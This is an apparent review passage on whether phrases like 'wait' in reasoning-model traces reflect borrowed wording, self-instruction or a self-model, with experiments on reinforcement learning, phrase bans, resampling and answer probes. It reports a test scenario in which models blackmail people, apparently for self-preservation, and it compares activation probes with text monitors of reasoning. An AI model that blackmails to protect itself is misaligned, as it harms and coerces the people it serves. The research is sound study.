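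Other work published that year also suggests that reflection starts before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave partly pretrained models their own incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait," and reported that they could respond with "I think I got it wrong." *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a small Qwen base model rarely reflects in its output, although its activations already differ between reflective text and other text.

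Liu and colleagues also tested whether reflection was associated with better answers by sampling 100 R1-Zero responses per question and comparing those that contained reflection with those that did not. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This is weaker evidence against reflection than it looks, because a model that reflects when an attempt is going badly will reflect most in its worst attempts, and might have done even worse without reflecting.

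R1 writes "I" in its traces more often than R1-Zero does because DeepSeek trained it to. According to the company's report, R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person altogether. For R1, the model it released to the public, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, then had a language model rewrite more in the same way. It trained R1 on the results because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. DeepSeek warns that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. So the "I" in a sentence like "I should reconsider" is very poor evidence that R1, or any of the many smaller models trained on its output, attributes its reasoning to itself.

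### Four habits and how models get them

How much a base model already reflects might affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave the same training to two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both played poorly at first, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%.

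The researchers used another language model to look for four habits in the traces: verification (checking a result), backtracking, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four before training, at much higher rates than Llama, and its improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of either throughout. A much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of these habits but still rarely backtracked.

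They then primed the models by fine-tuning them on a small set of example traces before reinforcement learning began. Llama primed with backtracking and other habits improved as much as Qwen. Priming with empty traces, or with traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens, left Llama at 30–35%, so the improvement did not come from extra length. Examples whose answers were all wrong worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same habits. This resembles the experiments by Kambhampati's group in which models learned from invalid traces, but here the form of the reasoning mattered.

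This result fits poorly with the borrowed-language reading, because Llama acquired the habits by imitation and they still made a large difference to what it could learn. However, the priming examples contained both the habits and the words that go with them, so the experiment cannot show whether the words contributed anything. Some evidence suggests that models can do without the words. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found a solution. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also mentions a replication of R1's training in which a model corrected itself in complex ways without the human-sounding "aha".

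Of the four habits, subgoal setting is closest to phrases like "let me focus on the units first". When the priming examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. When the examples contained only subgoal setting and backtracking, subgoal setting persisted. At least in Countdown, then, reinforcement learning seems to have kept phrases that review completed work more reliably than phrases that announce the next step.

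Gandhi and colleagues also searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were uncommon even there. To test whether a model could learn these habits from such text, they made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the habits often and one from documents that showed almost none. Llama trained on the first set went on to match Qwen, while Llama trained on the second improved little. This is good causal evidence that the habits can come from data. However, a Qwen model had rewritten all the documents into questions, thoughts and answers, so some of the wording may be Qwen's.

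### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that did not write "wait". Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. No other opener they looked for, such as "hmm" or "hold on", took its place. By contrast, fine-tuning on reasoning traces introduced the word in 13 of 14 models whose base lacked it.

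| Model and training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per thousand tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning on a base without the word | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning on a base with the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
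| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning after researchers seeded the word | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

OLMo-3 is particularly informative because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. "Wait" was almost absent after the main part of pretraining and became common during mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then multiplied its frequency. This fits with R1-Zero, whose base model occasionally wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning made it frequent. But the word did not become more frequent when Kou and colleagues applied their own reinforcement learning recipe to the same OLMo-3 base.

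In the last row of the table, a model first learned to open sentences with "Wait" from 512 correct traces and was then trained by reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, while accuracy nearly doubled. Perhaps the model had learned "Wait" as a habit that caught no errors, and reinforcement learning removed it because it was useless. That explanation is uncertain, because the neutral word "Next" also fell to about an eighth of its seeded rate in a matching run.

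These results strongly support the borrowed-language reading of where the phrases come from. They also show that a model can become much better at mathematics without ever writing "wait". Such a model may still recheck its work, since Kou and colleagues counted words and a model can recheck without writing such words. The results do not identify particular source texts. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) looked for those by searching OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages often used in pretraining, for passages similar to "aha moment" phrases. Many matches came from discussion forums, where several people proposed approaches, backtracked and corrected errors. The paper suggests that long reasoning traces may derive from human dialogue, but notes that forums make up much of the collection anyway.

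### Traces as conversations among several voices

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that reasoning models reason in something like dialogue. They collected traces for 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count conversational behaviours, such as asking a question and answering it. After adjusting for trace length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain a question-and-answer exchange than those of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base. Conversational behaviours were also more common on harder problems.

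They also asked Gemini to divide each trace among the distinct voices in it. In a trace about rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it found seven, including one that proposed alternatives and another that objected when a proposal added new ideas. To check that Gemini could do this, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four.

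If a reasoning trace is a conversation, "wait" may be more like one speaker interrupting another than a thinker correcting herself. The "I" in "I should reconsider" would then refer to whichever character is speaking, much as Shanahan's role-play account suggests. A model that represents several speakers might track who proposed what without representing any of them as itself.

However, the evidence for separate voices is not very strong. Kim and colleagues count "Wait, that can't be right..." as a conflict between perspectives, so one person correcting her own sum aloud would count as two perspectives. The debates tested whether Gemini could separate different people, but not whether it would wrongly divide one person's thinking. It did find a single voice in one of DeepSeek-V3's traces. Language models can also be unreliable judges. Kou and colleagues had two models label revisions in 60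 sentences from OLMo-3. By one model's labels, revisions fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning, while by human experts' labels they rose from 1.3% to 15.9%.

There is better evidence that the conversational form has an effect. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on dialogues and another on monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers, then trained both on Countdown. After 150 steps, the dialogue version had reached 40% accuracy and the monologue version about 18%. In a smaller model trained on R1's traces, they found an internal feature that responds to words like "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening it raised Countdown accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% but also increased verification and backtracking, so the gain may have come from checking rather than from conversation itself. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion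 among simulated people or one simulated mind imagining such a discussion.

### Drift away from human wording

Fine-tuning keeps a model close to the texts it learns from, but reinforcement learning need not. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why with some simple mathematics. Let *x* be the problem, *z* the trace and *y* the correct answer. When only the answer earns a reward, the expected reward on a problem is the probability of answering correctly:

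π(*y*|*x*) = Σ_z π(*z*|*x*) π(*y*|*x*, *z*)

The traces affect the training objective only through the sum, so training can replace ordinary traces with peculiar ones without penalty if the peculiar ones lead to the right answer as often.

They define language drift as the average over problems of *D*(*P*‖π) = Σ *P* log(*P*/π), where *P* is the distribution of what people would write and π is the model's. The sum is large when the model almost never writes things that people often would. They prove that drift has an upper limit under fine-tuning but not under reinforcement learning of this kind, and that holding drift below any fixed level limits the reward a model can reach.

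These theorems concern what training permits, so how far wording drifts in practice is an empirical question. Drift in this sense need not look strange. A model that always wrote the same ordinary solution would count as having drifted far, because it would hardly ever write the other solutions people come up with. The proof about reward also holds if only the answers change and the traces stay the same.

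Some reasoning traces drift far from ordinary prose. Sullivan and Koller reproduce internal reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that contains fragments such as "Ear illusions". They also cite a study in which removing illegible passages from traces considerably harmed performance. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek rewarded a smaller model for keeping to one language, the model's coding scores fell slightly and its maths scores held up.

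OLMo-3's use of "wait" changed during reinforcement learning. The share of occurrences with the usual comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common, and the average sentence beginning with the word shortened from 11.8 words to 6.1. Some of this change may be a malfunction. With less random sampling, the model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per thousand tokens, and 29% of its responses reached the length limit, which suggests that it was sometimes stuck in a loop.

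Copying human text does not explain these changes, since they occurred after the model had learned the word and moved its use further from ordinary usage. That counts against a version of the borrowed-language reading in which the phrases remain simple imitations. It does not support the self-model reading, however, because if training can change how a model uses a word, the word's English meaning becomes a less reliable guide to the model's internal processes.

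### A borrowed word can acquire a function

Kou and colleagues tested whether "wait" had acquired a function of its own. They borrowed their methods from the study of changes like that of "going to", which once described only movement and now also expresses the future. They gave OLMo-3 partial solutions to maths problems, each in a correct version and a version with one arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

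Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without; afterwards, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. The standard measure *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) shows how well a signal separates two cases, where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false alarm rate and *z* converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. It is zero when the signal is equally common with and without errors. For "wait", *d*′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more frequent.

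So "wait" already carried information about errors before reinforcement learning, when OLMo-3 had only recently picked up the word from its training data. The borrowed-language reading correctly explains where the word came from, but any claim that the word reflects nothing is wrong for this model. The result is little evidence of a self-model, because the experimenters had put the errors into the text. The test also measures when "wait" appears, not what effect the word has, so the model might have gone back to correct the error without writing it.

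## Removing, inserting and resampling the phrases

Researchers test what a phrase such as "wait" does by changing the words of a trace and letting the unaltered model continue from there. If the rest of the trace then tends to come out differently, the words had an effect.

### Forcing a model to continue

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning traces and then lengthened its reasoning with a method they call budget forcing. Whenever the model was about to write the special marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers blocked the marker, added "Wait" and let the model continue. In their example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it reread the question, went through the letters again and found three.

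On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, budget forcing raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. Traces with budget forcing averaged about 7,300 tokens. Accuracy levelled off at six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often could trap the model in a loop. The researchers also tried forcing two continuations with other words, or with no word at all.

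| Intervention | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Two continuations, no word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Two continuations, "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Two continuations, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Two continuations, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" did best, but its lead over "Hmm" comes from a single AIME problem. Forcing the model to continue without adding a word lowered accuracy on the two larger tests, so continuing alone does not explain the benefit. The comparison did not include a neutral word such as "Next", so the model may have responded to the meaning of "Wait" or just needed a way to begin a new sentence.

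Forcing a model to reconsider can also make correct answers wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, gave a small Qwen model the same maths problems twice, the second time with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32% to 41%, but nearly a quarter of the answers that had been right became wrong. Some of these would probably have changed on any second attempt, since the model samples its answers at random. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, because models switched back and forth between answers. If "wait" only expressed a doubt the model already had, inserting it after a correct answer should prompt a brief check at most, so abandoning the correct answer fits better with the reading that "wait" is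 a self-instruction.

### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed such phrases in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Their method, NoWait, sets the logits of 17 words so low that the model practically never writes them. The list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "check", but also ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any".

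With the phrases banned, three models trained by reinforcement learning produced traces that were 13–31% shorter on mathematics competition problems, while accuracy changed by between −3 and +6 points. The models still checked their work. On one problem, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and tested its solution in both equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

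This counts against a strict self-instruction reading, under which a model that cannot write "wait" should tend to leave its errors uncorrected. But a model can also instruct itself in words that are not banned. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) gives an example in which a model that was banned from using doubt words did its checking in Chinese.

The scores of smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating traces, fell much more, by over 5 points on the 2024 AIME and over 12 on the 2025 one. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model depend on the form of the traces it learned from. That would fit Kou and colleagues' finding that models usually pick up "wait" from other models' traces. Size could also explain the difference, since the imitating models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the comparison model had 32 billion.

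Even the result for the larger model is uncertain. Luo and Chen (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B in *DoubtLess*, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell by 14.4 points, compared with two or three in the original. They had to reconstruct the list of banned tokens because Wang and colleagues had not published the final version. The test also has only 30 problems, so a few answers can change the score substantially. A ban may also lower accuracy because the model cannot write "but" in an ordinary argument, which has little to do with self-direction.

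### Making another check less likely

Luo and Chen's own method, DoubtLess, leaves every word available and changes how likely the model is to write it at each point. It uses a second, much smaller model with the same vocabulary. For each token of the trace, it works as follows:

1. The large model, Qwen3-32B, computes its logits for the next token, *z*_base.
2. The small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the problem and the trace so far under an instruction to go straight to the answer and not recheck anything. This gives the logits *z*_brief.
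3. The small model also reads the same text under an instruction to double-check every step, which gives *z*_verbose.
4. The program adds the difference to the large model's logits, multiplied by a strength α, which is normally 5:

*z* = *z*_base + α(*z*_brief − *z*_verbose)

5. The program then samples the next token, but only from those the large model already considered reasonably likely.

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies the large model's probability for each token by (*p*_brief/*p*_verbose)^(α/*T*), then rescales the results to sum to one. *T* is the sampling temperature, here 0.6, so the exponent is about 8.3 and small differences between the small model's two probabilities have large effects. Suppose the large model has just written the answer 75, and its next-token probabilities are 60% for "Wait" and 40% for "So". The small model gives "Wait" 24% under the brief instruction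 and 30% under the thorough one, a ratio of 0.8. It gives "So" the same probability under both. Since 0.8 to the power 8.3 is about 0.16, the chance of "Wait" falls from 60% to about 19%.

The end-of-trace marker keeps the large model's own logit. The trace ends sooner because the words that would start another check become less likely relative to the marker.

DoubtLess acts mainly after a first answer because that is when the two instructions make a difference. While the model is working towards an answer, a brief reasoner and a thorough one would both continue the derivation. Once the answer appears, the brief one would stop and the thorough one would check again. On correct traces for the 2025 AIME, Luo and Chen found that the disagreement between the small model's two sets of predictions was seven times larger after the correct answer first appeared than before.

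Across seven sets of math, science and programming problems, DoubtLess shortened traces by 31% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, though Luo and Chen describe accuracy as unchanged. In correct runs, it cut the reasoning after the answer first appeared by half and the reasoning before that by a fifth. On one problem, Qwen3-32B normally wrote 2,369 tokens after reaching the correct answer, repeatedly returning to the divisors of 56, but it wrote 523 with DoubtLess.

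Applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen tokens changed the overall length by only 1%, so the effect depends on which tokens the small model pushes down. Reversing the sign of α made traces on the 2025 AIME 26% longer. "Wait" and "but" were at least as frequent per thousand tokens as before. The model made fewer checks but still opened them with the same words.

The small model has no access to the large model's activations and could not solve many of these problems, but it can predict from the text alone where another check is likely to begin. Luo and Chen suggest that this depends largely on the form of the text. Many of the later "waits" may therefore come from a habit of checking once an answer is written, not from hidden doubt. In Vitenko's experiments with a small Qwen model, checks that began when the answer was already right left it unchanged 97% of the time.

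Some checks are still useful. Doubling the strength of DoubtLess lowered the score on the 2025 AIME by 7.8 points. Using a somewhat larger second model at the usual strength shortened traces by 58% and lowered accuracy by 22 points, though adjustments that strong may also disrupt the calculation itself.

### How much one sentence matters

Inserted words may be ones the model would never have written at that point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by measuring the effect of sentences the model had written itself. They used 20 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on R1's traces, worked on hard maths problems. For each sentence *S*, they sampled 100 continuations that kept *S* and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence *T* in its place. Because *T* is often *S* in other words, they used only the continuations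 in which the two differed in meaning. The sentence's counterfactual importance is

importance(*S*) = *D*(*p*(*A*′ | *T* differs from *S*) ‖ *p*(*A*))

where *A* is the final answer when the model keeps *S* and *A*′ is the final answer when it writes *T* instead. *D* is the measure that Sullivan and Koller used for language drift, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*).

Suppose *S* is "I should check the carry". When the model writes *S*, it answers 75 in 90% of continuations and 65 in 10%. When it writes something else instead, it answers 75 in 60% and 65 in 40%. The importance of *S* is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

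For "8 + 7 is 15", the shares might be 90% and 10% with the sentence and 88% and 12% without it, which gives about 0.002. The model needs this step to get the right answer, but if it doesn't write the step here, it will almost always write it a little later.

Bogdan and colleagues found that planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, consistently scored higher than calculations and recalled facts. The pattern also held for a Llama model. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranks calculations first. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, and was on course to give the wrong answer, 20. Then it wrote a sentence that began converting the number to decimal, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The older method would have missed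 this effect, because the model had not yet done the calculation when it wrote that sentence.

Sentences that only check earlier work, such as "Let me verify", scored lower than plans and expressions of uncertainty. This suggests that self-directing phrases in these traces seem to matter most when they introduce or change an approach. The measure counts changes for the worse as well as for the better, so a sentence with a high score did not necessarily help.

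An idea removed at one point often returns later, so a follow-up paper, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), kept resampling until the idea stayed away and counted how many rounds this took. Its main test was a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Plans had a larger effect. The self-preservation statements are about motives, not the control of thought, but they are a clear case of a model writing about itself with little effect on what it does.

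Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a sentence that might deter the model from blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or a pause to reconsider. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Experiments that insert a stock "Wait" may therefore underestimate the effect of the model's own phrases.

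### Does the model do what it announces?

A model that writes "let me check the units" might check them, check something else or check nothing. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* found that an opening "Wait" usually begins a step of reflection in small reasoning models, so these models seem to follow through in some way.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro applied a stricter standard. They counted a shift only where a phrase such as "wait" came with a real change in the reasoning, and found one in about 6% of traces. This is not a rate of follow-through, because a model that rechecks its work and finds it correct has also done what it announced.

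Bogdan and colleagues' method can measure follow-through more directly. They compared how often a later sentence *F* appears with and without *S*:

importance(*S* → *F*) = P(*F* | *S*) − P(*F* | *T* differs from *S*)

In one trace, the model was asked how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a sentence like "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Late in the trace, the model wrote that it would check the hundreds place again "just to be thorough". This raised the probability of a sentence like "Correct. And for the tens place..." by 0.43.

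So the announcement made a matching sentence more likely, but a model can write "Correct" without having counted anything. The check was also of the hundreds place, where the model had correctly counted 89 fours. Its error was in the units place, where it had counted 48 instead of 49, and its final answer was wrong.

Macar and colleagues looked at what the model wrote immediately after an inserted sentence. In the blackmail scenario, it changed its plan after 67% of the sentences it had produced itself, only acknowledged 21% and did not react to 11%. It also changed its plan after 65% of the handwritten sentences, although these barely affected the final decision. A model can evidently change its plan right after an inserted sentence and later return to the earlier one.

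Models do not always follow explicit instructions to check, either. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-14B was given evidence and a reasoning trace that contradicted it, the model's answer followed the trace in 72.2% of cases, and in 73.6% when it was told to check the trace against the evidence. Responses averaged 77 tokens with and without the instruction, so the model probably wrote no check. When it reasoned from scratch, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of cases. A model that doesn't check when a user tells it to may also fail to check after writing "let me check" itself.

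### Self-instruction or self-model?

The resampling results answer the objection that the same internal state might cause both "wait" and the recheck that follows it. Bogdan and colleagues start every continuation from the same text, so the model's activations up to that point are identical, and which sentence comes next depends on random draws. If the text after that sentence differs systematically depending on which sentence was drawn, the sentence caused the difference, much as random assignment in a medical trial lets researchers attribute a difference between groups to the treatment.

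Models also appear to draw on these sentences later. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, 2026) found that while models wrote correct answers, their attention kept returning to plans, reflections and conclusions in the trace. Attention alone does not show influence, but Bogdan and colleagues also blocked later positions from attending to a chosen sentence. The effects on later sentences correlated with the resampling results in 19 of 20 traces, though only weakly on average.

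Together, these results are good evidence for the self-instruction reading of some self-directing phrases. They also rule out the strongest form of the borrowed-language reading, in which the phrases have no effect on the reasoning.

A model with a self-model could produce the same results. Before "wait", it might represent itself as having added wrongly, which would make the word more likely. After "wait", it might represent itself as rechecking, and use that to direct the next step. Banning or resampling the word would then change the reasoning, just as it would in a model that merely reads the word and responds to it, so the change doesn't show that the model lacks a self-model.

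Sentences the model produced itself seem to have a greater effect more because they fit better with the text before them than because of who wrote them. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences the same model had written in other contexts, it changed its plan in the blackmail scenario after 62% of them, compared with 64% for sentences by other models. The greater effect therefore does not clearly support a self-model, which could lead a system to recognize its own decisions and give them more weight.

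## Answers fixed before the stated doubts

Changing the words of a reasoning trace shows whether they affect what comes next, but not whether the model was in doubt when it wrote "I should reconsider". It may have settled on an answer long before. Reasoning is performative when the text continues as if the question were open after the answer is already fixed internally. Despite the name, a model can reason performatively without intending to mislead.

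If a model often expresses doubt about an answer it has already settled on, those phrases do not report its uncertainty, and the borrowed-language reading fits them better. To find such cases, researchers need to know which answer the model is on course to give at each point, regardless of what it writes in the trace.

### Predicting the answer from part of a trace

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its trace. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps of reasoning.

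The first method was to train probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations. An ordinary probe, which uses the activations at a single position, was right only 32% of the time, compared with about 28% for guessing. An attention probe instead uses a weighted average of the activations at every position so far, with learned weights. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, it was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. The same kind of probe trained on random labels stayed near chance.

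For the second method, forced answering, the researchers cut the trace off, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and compared the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. The third method used only the text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the answer the trace pointed to, or none if there was no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three started low and rose gradually. To measure the difference, Boppana and colleagues divided the traces into twentieths and compared how fast each method's accuracy was rising. The gap between the probe and the monitor is the average of |Δ_probe − Δ_monitor|, where Δ is the slope of a smoothed accuracy curve.

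| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Because the measure compares slopes, a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would have a gap of zero. R1's gap of 0.012 means that its activations and text became informative at about the same rate, but the text could still have revealed less. The monitor was also told to give no answer rather than guess too early, which may have widened the gap on MMLU-Redux. A monitor more willing to guess might have caught up with the probe sooner.

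The probe's accuracy early in the trace also depended on model size. The researchers repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained on R1's output. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Its starting accuracy was higher in the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and highest in the full R1, with 671 billion. A small model has to work out questions that R1 can answer from memory, so how performative a trace is seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model.

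In one trace, R1 was answering a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe had over 90% confidence in the eventual answer before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached a threshold and using the probe's prediction as the answer. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU-Redux, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, they again kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. Their headline figures are token savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy.

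### Doubt in confident traces

The same researchers asked whether expressions of doubt also appear when the probe is confident. They used Gemini to label turning points, which are steps containing backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realization. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. These traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The corresponding rates for GPT-OSS were 0.053 and 0.096.

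*Reasoning Theater* reports that turning points occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief. Its figures support a weaker claim, since confident traces still had about half as many turning points per step as the others. Those others also include any trace in which confidence fell below 90% even once, even if the shift was small.

R1 sometimes writes "let me reconsider" when the probe shows no sign of doubt at any point, and the borrowed-language reading explains those cases well. Such phrases are more common in less confident traces, which favours the view that they reflect a control signal, with internal uncertainty making them more likely. But a hard question might both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more hesitant language, without either causing the other.

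If doubt in the text reflected a change inside the model, the two should occur close together. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between consecutive steps, then looked for turning points in the next ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. They found no such effect on GPQA-Diamond. A turning point did not make a later shift noticeably more likely on either dataset.

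GPT-OSS behaved differently. On MMLU-Redux, it reconsidered in 59% of cases after a shift and 35% without one, but on GPQA-Diamond, reconsiderations were less common after a shift. On both sets, reconsiderations also seemed to come before shifts. The researchers suggest that the words may drive the internal change in this model, which would fit the self-instruction reading. However, the results changed substantially when they varied the size of the shift or the number of steps, and they conclude that the timing follows no consistent pattern.

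The text and the probe's prediction can change together in individual traces. R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer. "Wait" would have been appropriate there. This single case cannot show whether the internal change or the words came first.

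### Steps that the answer does not depend on

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, asked a different question, which is how much the model's answer depends on each step it writes. Their true-thinking score combines two comparisons. Let *y* be the answer the model gives after its full trace, *s* the step in question and *C* everything before it. They make altered versions *s*′ and *C*′ by changing the numbers slightly, and after each version they force an answer with the words "The final result is". The score is

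½ ( |P(*y* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*, *s*′)| + |P(*y* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*′, *s*′)| )

The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when the earlier steps are intact. The second shows whether the step can produce the answer by itself when the earlier steps are wrong.

The invented trace ends with a check, "50 + 27 is 77, take away 2, and that is 75 again". Because the column addition has already given 75, altering the check might lower the probability of 75 only from 0.98 to 0.95. If the earlier steps contain errors, a correct check might give 75 a probability of 0.40 and an altered one 0.05. The score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.03 + 0.35) = 0.19. The first comparison alone would make the check look almost useless.

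In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces, steps on AIME problems scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. When newer and larger models worked on competition-style mathematics, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these decorative steps were self-checks, but most were ordinary calculations.

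A low-scoring step isn't always decorative. The score relies on making the model answer immediately, so it can miss steps that matter only for later calculations, as could the older method that Bogdan and colleagues improved on. That may also explain why later steps tend to score higher. However, removing the lower-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, so many of them were unnecessary once the rest of the trace existed. The score also works better for calculations than for a bare "Wait", which contains no numbers to alter.

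The same researchers then looked for an internal state that determines whether a model uses a step. They subtracted the average activations of low-scoring steps from those of high-scoring ones and called the result the TrueThinking direction. They ran two tests using steps with planted errors. When the model had answered correctly despite the error, they added the direction to see whether it would now follow the error. When the error had misled the model, they subtracted the direction to see whether it would ignore the error.

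On the AMC, another American mathematics competition, adding the direction made the Qwen model follow the error in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random direction. Subtracting it restored the right answer in 56% of cases, compared with 27% for a random direction. Other results were less clear. Adding the direction made a Llama model follow the error in only 18% of cases, less often than scaling up the model's attention to the step did. In a Nemotron model on AIME problems, subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 91% of cases, but a random direction did so in 77%. Much of the effect may therefore have come from disturbing the model in any way.

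The most relevant test for self-directing phrases used traces in which the model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on its earlier errors. Adding the direction to the check recovered the right answer in up to 51% of these cases and raised attention to the steered tokens by 193% on average.

A model can evidently write a valid check without using it, and researchers can partly control whether it uses the check. The direction is a plausible control signal for something like focus. But Zhao and colleagues chose which step to emphasize and pushed the model along the direction themselves. Their work doesn't show that a model sets the same state when it writes "let me focus", or that it represents itself as doing so.

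### What happens after the answer settles

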